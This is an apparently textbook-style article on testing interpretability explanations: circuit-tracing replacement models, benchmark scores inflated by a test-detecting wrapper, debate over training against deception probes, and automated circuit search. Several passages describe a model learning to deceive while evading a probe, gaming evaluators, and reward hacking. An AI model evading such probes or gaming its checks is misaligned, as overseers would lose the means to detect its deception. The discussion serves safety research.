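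### How Anthropic checked its substitute model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

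The largest substitute for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, the substitute often fails to reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction errors back as fixed corrections and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

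Two other scores measure how much the explanation relies on these corrections. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph in which tokens, features and errors influence later features and the output, and express each node's inputs as shares that add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that do not come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

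Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from errors, and that feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from errors:

replacement score = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 67%

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it counts the link between a feature and the output even where the explanation of the feature is incomplete. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A set of ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37.

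Neither score measures whether the original model works the way the graph describes, and the cross-layer transcoder, which scores better, may be less faithful in one respect. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven in which Copenhagen features each activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The average path through its graph was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders, which makes it much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph does not show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer version is unfaithful.

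They tested the mechanisms more directly by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. A feature's influence in the graph was a better predictor of how much ablating it would change the output than simpler measures such as its activation strength. For pairs of features, predicted influence and measured effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which connections matter most.

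Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared all the resulting activations. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The directions of the effects stayed partly similar, but their sizes became very different, which the researchers suspect is partly because the replacement model holds normalisation fixed.

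Larger transcoders reconstructed the original activations better and had higher completeness and replacement scores, but they were no more faithful on this test. As the transcoders grew, the directions of the effects matched slightly less well and the sizes considerably less well. A researcher who chose a transcoder by its reconstruction error or graph scores could therefore pick one that predicts the effects of interventions less accurately.

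Interventions on particular prompts gave more encouraging results. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the correct tens digit but ended as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though 92 would be expected from adding 6 to 6. The first result supports separate paths for size and last digit, but the second shows that the explanation does not predict exact answers.

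These tests are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups rose or fell. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a confirming result more likely. They also held attention fixed, so the tests could not detect effects that depend on where heads attend. In the indirect-object task, for example, the tests would miss how the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend. Other researchers can run similar checks with *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds these graphs, by setting features to chosen values and observing how the output changes.

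## Raising explanation scores without improving the explanation

Ameisen and colleagues' larger transcoders scored better without becoming more faithful, though nobody intended this. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately raised the scores of several explanation methods close to the maximum without changing the explanations or the model's predictions on ordinary text.

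### Scores for highlighted words

These explanations consist of highlighted input words. If a model classifies "I like this movie. The acting is great." as a positive review, a method might highlight "like" and "great". A circuit is a claim about which parts of the model produced the prediction, whereas highlights only indicate which parts of the text the prediction depended on. Researchers test the two in similar ways, by ablating components inside or outside the circuit and by deleting words inside or outside the highlights.

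Hsia and colleagues examined two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for such explanations. Let x be the full text, e the highlighted words and x \ e the remaining words. Let f be the model's confidence in the label that it predicted for the full text. Then:

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x \ e)

Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone make the model confident, and comprehensiveness is high if deleting them greatly lowers its confidence. ERASER gives sufficiency the opposite sign, but Hsia and colleagues reversed it so that higher is better for both scores. Suppose the model is 70% confident that a review is positive given the full review, 60% confident given only the highlighted words, and 40% confident without them. Sufficiency is then 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

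When the two scores are added, f(x) cancels:

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = f(e) − f(x \ e)

Both terms on the right are confidences between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model's confidence in its label is 1 given the highlights and 0 without them. The model's confidence on the full text doesn't affect the sum.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

A review with nine-tenths of its words missing is easy to tell apart from a normal one. Hsia and colleagues used this to build a wrapper around an existing model:

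1. They took every training text in three versions: the whole text, only the highlighted words, and only the rest.
2. They trained a second model, the detector, to recognise which version it was given and, for the two partial versions, which label the original model had predicted. With two labels, there are five cases.
3. If the detector recognises a whole text, the wrapper returns the original model's prediction.
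4. If it recognises highlights, the wrapper returns 100% confidence in the predicted label.
5. If it recognises a text without its highlights, the wrapper returns 0% confidence in that label.

In the example, f(e) becomes 1 and f(x \ e) becomes 0. Sufficiency rises to 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7, so their sum reaches its maximum of 1.

They tested the wrapper with four ways of choosing the top 10% of words. One used the model's attention, and another, integrated gradients, used the sensitivity of the output to each word. LIME estimates each word's effect by deleting words and observing the change. The last method highlighted words at random. The results on film reviews were:

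| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, model alone | With wrapper | Sum of both scores, model alone | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The model's F1 score, which measures how well it classifies whole reviews, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random highlights use no information about the model, but with the wrapper they scored 0.77, about twice as high as the best ordinary method without it. On yes/no questions about short passages, where the detector for LIME was 99.8% accurate, LIME with the wrapper reached the maximum score of 1.00.

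Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness because it had more room to rise. On the film reviews, the original model was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted words were removed, and it was already 85.8% confident when given only those words.

No researcher would publish the wrapper as an advance in explanation, because it is plainly a cheat. Hsia and colleagues answer that people are supposed to optimise a benchmark, so a good one should be hard to do well on without real progress. They cite ImageNet, a benchmark on which lower error rates did require better image recognition. Their experiment shows how high the scores can go without better explanations, but not how much the published scores of honest methods are inflated.

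Scores that no one has tried to inflate have a related problem. When the highlighted words are removed, a model's confidence may drop because those words mattered or because the remaining text is unlike anything it was trained on. One earlier proposal was to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words removed, but this tests a different model from the one that needed explaining.

### Fooling a separate evaluator

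EVAL-X, the other set of scores that Hsia and colleagues attacked, was meant to resist a different kind of cheating. Some systems select a few words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Such a system could select a full stop whenever it is going to answer "positive" and a comma for "negative". The classifier would then get the intended answer every time, even though the punctuation mark doesn't explain it.

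To detect this, EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator trained to predict the correct label from texts with random words missing. The evaluator hasn't learned to associate a full stop with any particular label, so its accuracy should fall well below the system's own. Hsia and colleagues counted a 10% drop as detection.

They evaded it by replacing the punctuation with more suitable words. After obtaining the model's prediction, they selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, measured by:

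likelihood ratio = frequency of the word in texts with the predicted label / its frequency in other texts

With ten selected words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the model itself, so the method passed. With five words, the evaluator was 77.6% accurate, and the method failed. The model may well have relied on some of the selected words, since a word like "superb" is both typical of positive reviews and a good reason to call a review positive. But the method used no information about the model except its answer, so any such match is a coincidence.

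Someone with access to the evaluator can raise an explanation's score with a single word, by trying words from the review until one produces the desired label. Working without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator on the same data and combined their votes. The resulting explanations passed once they were at least 50 words long.

### From input words to components

Hsia and colleagues experimented only on input words, so applying their results to circuits relies on analogy. The analogy is partly sound, because ablation can also create conditions that never occur in ordinary use, as when Makelov and colleagues' patch pushed a dormant neuron to a new value. In both cases, the score depends on how the model behaves under these conditions, and good predictions on ordinary text do little to constrain that behaviour.

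The wrapper exploits this by changing the model. Circuit researchers usually study a trained model with fixed weights, so they cannot program its response to ablation, but they can choose the circuit. The attack on EVAL-X is therefore the closer parallel, because it keeps the model fixed and searches for explanations that the evaluator scores highly. An algorithm that searches for high-scoring circuits does much the same, with the ablated model as its evaluator.

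The wrapper matters again if the model is still being trained and the training reward depends partly on a measurement of the model's internals. Training could then change how the model responds to the measurement without anyone building a detector by hand.

### Training on signals from inside the model

Researchers who train models this way usually use probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations and estimate, for example, whether the model's statement is false. Developers can use a probe to check a finished model or include its output in the training reward. The dispute is mainly about whether a probe used in training is still useful for checking the finished model.

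Suppose training penalises activations that a probe classifies as deceptive. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by deceiving in a way that produces activations the probe doesn't recognise. The probe's output is the same in both cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes both and agrees with them about language models. Losing such checks would now do more harm. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic is increasingly concerned that models' written reasoning will become less informative, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent.

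The argument became more heated in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire set out plans to use its tools to guide training. In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in pirate slang. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to identify what each text would teach and let developers keep only the arithmetic. He accepts that crude versions of this fail. If developers delete the pirate-related part of each update, the model finds another way to represent it, and a model trained directly against a probe learns to evade it. He proposes to avoid working against the training process by giving the model an easier way to succeed than evading the tool.

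*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a short post by Satya Benson (2026), asks whether this escapes the usual objection. One reply was that it would escape it only if researchers could interpret every part of the update correctly, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

Goodfire's first experiment tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Some probes flagged doubtful claims, the model wrote a correction or retraction, and other probes graded it to set the reward. The researchers ran these probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could not raise its reward by changing its activations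 without also changing its text.

According to Goodfire's summary of the experiment, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Inserting corrections into the text contributed 35 points by keeping the model from building on its earlier mistakes, and the corrected claims themselves contributed 12.5. Inserting corrections prevented many later errors even in the untrained model, so the 58% figure greatly overstates the effect of the training.

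The probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, so the model hadn't learned to hide the information. This result matters more for the dispute because it counts against the prediction that any training on a probe soon ruins the probe, though Goodfire calls it "only a first data point". It is also a favourable case, because the model could easily earn the reward by admitting a doubtful claim. A model that could complete its task only by deceiving someone would have more to gain from evading a probe.

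A frozen copy doesn't prevent all evasion either. Byrnes points out that if a model happens to deceive in a way that the probe misses, reinforcement learning will make it more likely to do so again. A probe that detects accurately can also work poorly as a reward. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a small model trained on arithmetic puzzles. A probe identified the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe's output to the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a failure without further training. The researchers used a score based on a robot model's internal features to choose among its proposed actions. The chosen actions scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot was no more successful at its tasks.

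Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. He worries more about retraining a probe during training than about training against a fixed one. If the probe is fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards, but retraining it every 100 steps pushes the model to become unreadable to probes in general. Nanda presents these as guesses that need testing. He also doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on a model's internals, so the check that critics want to protect may not be very useful so far.

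One critic replied under Nanda's post that the two proxies differ in whether they leave developers a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the activations, but training on the activations may leave them nothing else to check. The critic also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that there are many ways to examine activations, and training that defeats one may leave others intact.

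McGrath proposes to build on this by training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He concedes that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent information, so a model that goes undetected by one tool may go undetected by several. The attack on EVAL-X illustrates the risk. Its evaluator was separate from the system under test, but imitations of the evaluator trained on the same data were similar enough to defeat it. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a critic guessed that Goodfire's approach would make interpretability harder overall. McGrath replied that he would endorse these methods for training a frontier model only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue", which substantially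 changed the critic's view of Goodfire's plans. The critic agreed that separate tools for training and testing might help and supported research to measure the effect, but doubted that Goodfire was the best organisation to do it.

Probes can also influence training less directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task, and suggests using them to halt training runs and find faulty tasks for developers to repair. The model isn't rewarded for satisfying the probe. If developers kept changing the tasks until the probe stopped detecting anything, they would still be selecting for models that don't trigger it, but much more weakly than if the probe supplied thousands of reward signals.

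## Automatic circuit search and the worse circuits it can prefer

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, and a circuit can include or omit each of them. That is too many to examine by hand, so researchers have written algorithms that find circuits automatically. These algorithms usually decide which connections to keep by using a faithfulness score or an estimate of one that takes less compute.

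When an algorithm keeps connections because they raise the score, a high final score mainly confirms that the search worked. Wang and colleagues instead built their circuit from evidence about what individual heads do, so the 87% they measured afterwards was a partly independent test.

### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which starts with the whole model and cuts it down. The researcher supplies clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold, τ. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

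1. Choose a component, beginning with the output, and one of the connections leading into it.
2. Replace the activation on that connection with its value from the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.
4. If the rise is smaller than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, keep it.
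5. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move on to earlier components.

For example, if τ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.050, the search removes a connection when doing so raises the divergence to 0.053, but keeps it when doing so would raise the divergence to 0.080. It also removes a connection when doing so lowers the divergence to 0.045, even if the connection contributes to the model's behaviour and removing it only offsets the effect of an earlier removal. Small increases can add up. With τ at 0.001, the search would accept a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0005, for a total increase of 0.5. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit whose output diverges further from the model's.

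ACDC did very well on the later-year task, which researchers call Greater-Than. It kept 68 connections, all of which human analysts had already found, covering all five types of component in the analysts' circuit. It was less reliable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm tested the connections. Order matters when two components can do the same job. Removing the first has no effect, but removing the second then has a large one, so the one tested last stays in the circuit.

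On the indirect-object task, ACDC recovered the published circuit less well when it used logit difference as its score instead of KL divergence. This is probably because removing a negative head raises the logit difference, which makes the removal look like an improvement.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC runs the model once for every connection it tests. In *MechRL*, a comparison of search methods on GPT-2 small, it needed between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs per behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method is called edge attribution patching (EAP), because researchers call connections edges:

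estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the score

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. If an activation is a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and the logit difference falls by 0.1 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. Estimating the effect of every connection takes only one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients together. The algorithm then keeps the connections with the largest absolute estimates.

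The estimate is first-order, so it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean activation. This is often wrong. When Syed and colleagues tested the estimates on the Python documentation task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in measured effects and were typically about twice as large as the measured effects. EAP cannot use KL divergence, because the divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Every gradient there is therefore zero, and every connection appears useless.

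Despite these errors, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. As Syed and colleagues acknowledge, the published circuits may contain mistakes. A researcher who already had a reliable circuit would not need the search.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed a version called EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs

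Averaging the gradients helps when the score is flat near the clean input. In a simplified case, the score equals the activation up to 2.5 and stays at 2.5 beyond that. The clean activation is 5 and the corrupted one is 0, so the true effect is −2.5. At 5 the gradient is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG with five steps takes the gradient at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where it is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is −5 × 0.4 = −2. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero at the intermediate points.

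On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The largest differences were on subject–verb agreement (such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are") and on naming a word's category. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at around 60% of the logit difference, while circuits based on the measured effect of each connection soon passed 80%. EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying the few connections that matter most, although its estimates were not consistently closer to the measured effects.

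The saving in compute comes with larger circuits. In models with more than 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. In *MechRL*, ACDC returned the smallest circuits on nine of ten behaviours, though on one of the nine, recalling capital cities, it never reached the required faithfulness.

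### Overlap with a known circuit

The early comparisons judged an algorithm by how much its circuit overlapped with one that people had found. Hanna and colleagues show that this can be misleading, because a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still fail. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had about 1,000 connections. Unlike the other methods, EAP didn't give a high rank to the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. Nearly everything later in the model depends on that connection, but a measure of overlap gives it the same weight as any other.

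They tested this further by running each task's circuit on other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuit for completing "Tirana, the capital of" and the one for naming categories had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the behaviour on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Two circuits can therefore perform very differently on each other's tasks despite having a single overlap score. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks.

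Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Much of this comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness, which is right if the aim is to find out whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. But they also recognise that checking overlap with human findings can reveal missing parts, such as negative heads, whose absence may raise a circuit's faithfulness score. Their own most faithful circuit for naming categories outperformed circuits based on measured effects, but they warn that this might be because it lacked important negative heads.

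### Two scores for two purposes

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues deal with negative heads by giving each search method two scores. They ask the method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate the proportion of the logit difference that each recovers. Let f(k) be this proportion for a circuit containing a share k of the connections. The two scores are:

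CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far they are from the full model, and zero is best. If one method's circuits recover 120% of the full model's performance at nearly every circuit size and another's recover 80%, their CPRs are about 1.2 and 0.8, but both have a CMD of about 0.2. Recovery above 100% therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

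Both scores summarise a whole range of circuit sizes, so a method cannot gain by reporting only its best circuit. But the areas give equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with up to a tenth of the connections determine only a tenth of the result, even though these are the circuits small enough for a person to study.

EAP-IG generally did best on both scores. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the indirect-object task using a circuit they had specified, so that they could check how well each method recovered it. They measured recovery as the probability that the method ranked a random connection from that circuit above a random connection from outside it. The table compares this probability with CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small.

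| Method | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Recovery of the specified circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The method with the best CMD was worse than random at finding the specified circuit, and a method with a poor CMD was among the best at finding it. A good CMD on GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a true circuit in another model. The table doesn't prove that CMD picks the wrong circuits within one model, because its two columns come from different models. The researchers also measured individual effects on fewer examples because measuring them is slow.

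### Checking a search for reward hacking

*MechRL* makes the score an explicit target by training a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits. The agent starts with the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can remove up to 30 of them, remove all the connections leaving one component, or stop. It receives a reward for any increase in this quantity:

w × (share of connections removed) − λ × (shortfall in faithfulness below a target)

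Here w and λ are fixed weights, and λ is much larger than w. Faithfulness is based on KL divergence. It is 1 when the circuit matches the model's predictions perfectly and 0 when the circuit is empty. The shortfall is zero once the circuit reaches the target, so the agent gains nothing by raising faithfulness further. This limits one form of over-optimisation, but the agent could still reach the target with a circuit that doesn't reflect how the model works.

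The study therefore applied three checks to circuits for seven behaviours on which the agent had not trained:

- **Recovery:** The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named, across the six behaviours with published components.
- **Necessity:** Removing the circuit from the full model reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity:** Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00 on every behaviour.

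Recovery is the most informative check, because the reward did not depend on what people had found. But it doesn't penalise extra connections. The agent's circuit for predicting "he" or "she" contained all seven known components and 628 connections, whereas ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.94 with 67 connections. The other two checks are easier to pass. A random circuit will usually lack something basic, such as the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, and removing a circuit that contains such a connection would damage almost any behaviour. Together, the three checks make it unlikely that the agent found a pure artefact, but the circuit could still include irrelevant parts alongside the mechanism.

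### Rounding errors in small scores

Search algorithms also depend on how accurately the score is calculated. Most connections have almost no effect on any given behaviour, so their KL divergences are tiny, and standard software calculates tiny divergences inaccurately. For example, if a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and a circuit gives them 50.01% and 49.99%, the two terms of the divergence are about −0.00009999 and +0.00010001, and their sum is about 0.00000002. An error of one part in 5,000 in either term is as large as the divergence itself.

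Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured errors in the KL divergence scores from a library for circuit experiments that runs on PyTorch, a widely used package for neural networks. They counted a connection's score as wrong if it was more than 10% off or negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. At the default 32-bit precision, thousands of scores were negative, and the scores were wrong for 19% of connections on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 46% on the later-year task in the same model, and 59% on the indirect-object task in the larger GPT-2 medium.

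The errors behind these percentages matter little for most circuit searches. They were concentrated in scores below about 0.000001, and the ACDC thresholds in *MechRL* were at least a thousand times higher. The 1,000 highest-scoring connections were also the same as in an accurate calculation. The errors matter more to anyone who uses a very low threshold or saves memory by working in 16 bits. In GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections were correct at 16 bits. Yang and colleagues fix nearly all of these errors by calculating the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities.

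### Comparing circuits of equal size

Better arithmetic and faster searches help only if better circuits score higher. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of parts, so neither circuit had an advantage from being larger.

They used four tasks in pretrained language models: the indirect-object, later-year and Python documentation tasks, and completing acronyms. They added ten tasks from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers trained to carry out specified circuits, so their mechanisms are known. These models are far simpler than language models, and each implements only one algorithm. *InterpBench* treats them as a minimum standard, on the grounds that a method that fails on them will not succeed on a large model. Writing down the known circuit still takes care. For one task, Geng and colleagues found that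 copying the 30 listed connections would have left out part of the computation, and that a full version needed 587.

Each circuit received two measurements on separate sets of 100 prompts:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, on validation prompts)

Q = percentage of the circuit's answers that match the model's, on held-out prompts

F is an ordinary faithfulness score, which the researchers calculated under resampling, mean and zero ablation. They measured Q only under resampling, using activations from three other prompts for each held-out prompt. For Q, they judged the circuit's answer against the model's, even when the model was wrong, except on the later-year task, where they accepted any later year.

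In each pair, they called the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. A score misranks the pair if:

Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

Some misranking is inevitable because divergence depends on how much the probabilities change, while accuracy depends only on which name is more likely. If the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, a circuit that reverses these has a divergence of 0.0008 but gives the wrong answer. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and the circuit gives her 60%, the divergence is 0.23 but the answer is right. The experiment shows how often such differences give the worse circuit a better score.

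Geng and colleagues first made circuits without any search, by replacing anywhere from one part to three-quarters of the parts in known circuits with random parts from outside them. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the *InterpBench* tasks. The score therefore misranks circuits even when no algorithm has optimised it.

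They then ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method returned. Three of the methods were EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC. The fourth, Edge-SP, gives every connection an adjustable weight and trains the weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few connections as possible. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked on the pretrained-model tasks. Probability difference is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

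| Circuits from | Score | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | KL divergence | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | KL divergence | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | KL divergence | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | KL divergence | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All four methods | KL divergence | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All four methods | Logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
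| All four methods | Probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% |

The misranking rate changes little with the score but a lot with the ablation. The percentages include pairs with the same Q, which no score can misrank. Without those pairs, Geng and colleagues' counts imply a misranking rate for KL divergence of about 21% under resampling and 49% under zero ablation, which is hardly better than chance.

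### What a wrong choice costs

The losses were usually small under resampling. KL divergence misranked 959 pairs of search outputs on the pretrained-model tasks, with a median difference in Q of 0.67 percentage points. Only 36 of the pairs differed by 5 points or more. On most of these tasks Q is based on 300 answers, so 0.67 points is two answers. A gap that small could easily close or reverse on another hundred prompts, so some of these misrankings may be sampling noise.

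Zero ablation led to larger errors. In 506 of the 2,192 pairs it misranked, the two circuits differed by at least 5 points. For Edge-SP circuits, the average loss in a misranked pair was nearly 12 points.

On the four pretrained-model tasks, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs of search outputs and 17.6% of pairs of circuits with a single random swap (306 of 1,740). The single-swap circuits are all about equally good. Under resampling, the misranking rates were 13–24% for search outputs and only 4–8% for the full set of circuits with random swaps, but many circuits in that set were so bad that any score would have rejected them. These results suggest that the main difficulty is telling good circuits apart, and that the searches did not generally find circuits that exploited the score.

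One result looks more like Goodhart's law. Geng and colleagues compared 30 indirect-object circuits found by EAP-IG with Wang and colleagues' circuit. In 23 of the 30 comparisons, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on KL divergence under resampling. The EAP-IG circuits matched 98.1% of the model's answers on average, and Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 99.0%. This did not happen with any of the other three search methods on this task.

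### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to what they call context distortion, the change in a circuit's inputs during ablation. This change may affect two circuits differently, and the less disrupted one can score higher even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. Like zeros, activations taken from real prompts can cause this problem, because an activation that is normal on one prompt may disrupt the computation on another.

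To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search outputs, half from pretrained models and half from *InterpBench*. KL divergence had to misrank each pair on both sets of prompts, and Q had to differ by at least 0.5 points, which excluded the closest cases. They kept the circuits fixed and restored some of the ablated connections to the values they have in the ordinary model:

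1. Group the ablated connections by the component that receives them.
2. Choose 80% of the groups at random and restore them for both circuits.
3. Check on the validation prompts whether KL divergence now favours the better circuit.
4. Make ten attempts, then repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, where possible choosing from within a set that has already worked.
5. Check every successful set on the held-out prompts.

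At least one set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically involving the inputs to a single component. The ranking of two circuits can therefore depend on a few connections that are in neither circuit.

This is good evidence that the ablated context contributes to the errors, but 96% overstates its strength. The procedure allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. If a random restoration had a 10% chance of reversing any ranking, right or wrong, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs and count how many become wrong. The held-out check gives some protection because a restoration that worked only by chance on the first hundred prompts would often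 fail on the next hundred. When Geng and colleagues counted only the first successful set at each level, 95 cases still passed.

The experiment also doesn't provide a better score. Restored connections carry information from the full model that the circuit might not be able to compute, so the score could credit the circuit with computation done elsewhere in the model. Researchers ablate the rest of the model to prevent this. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

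### The limits of held-out agreement

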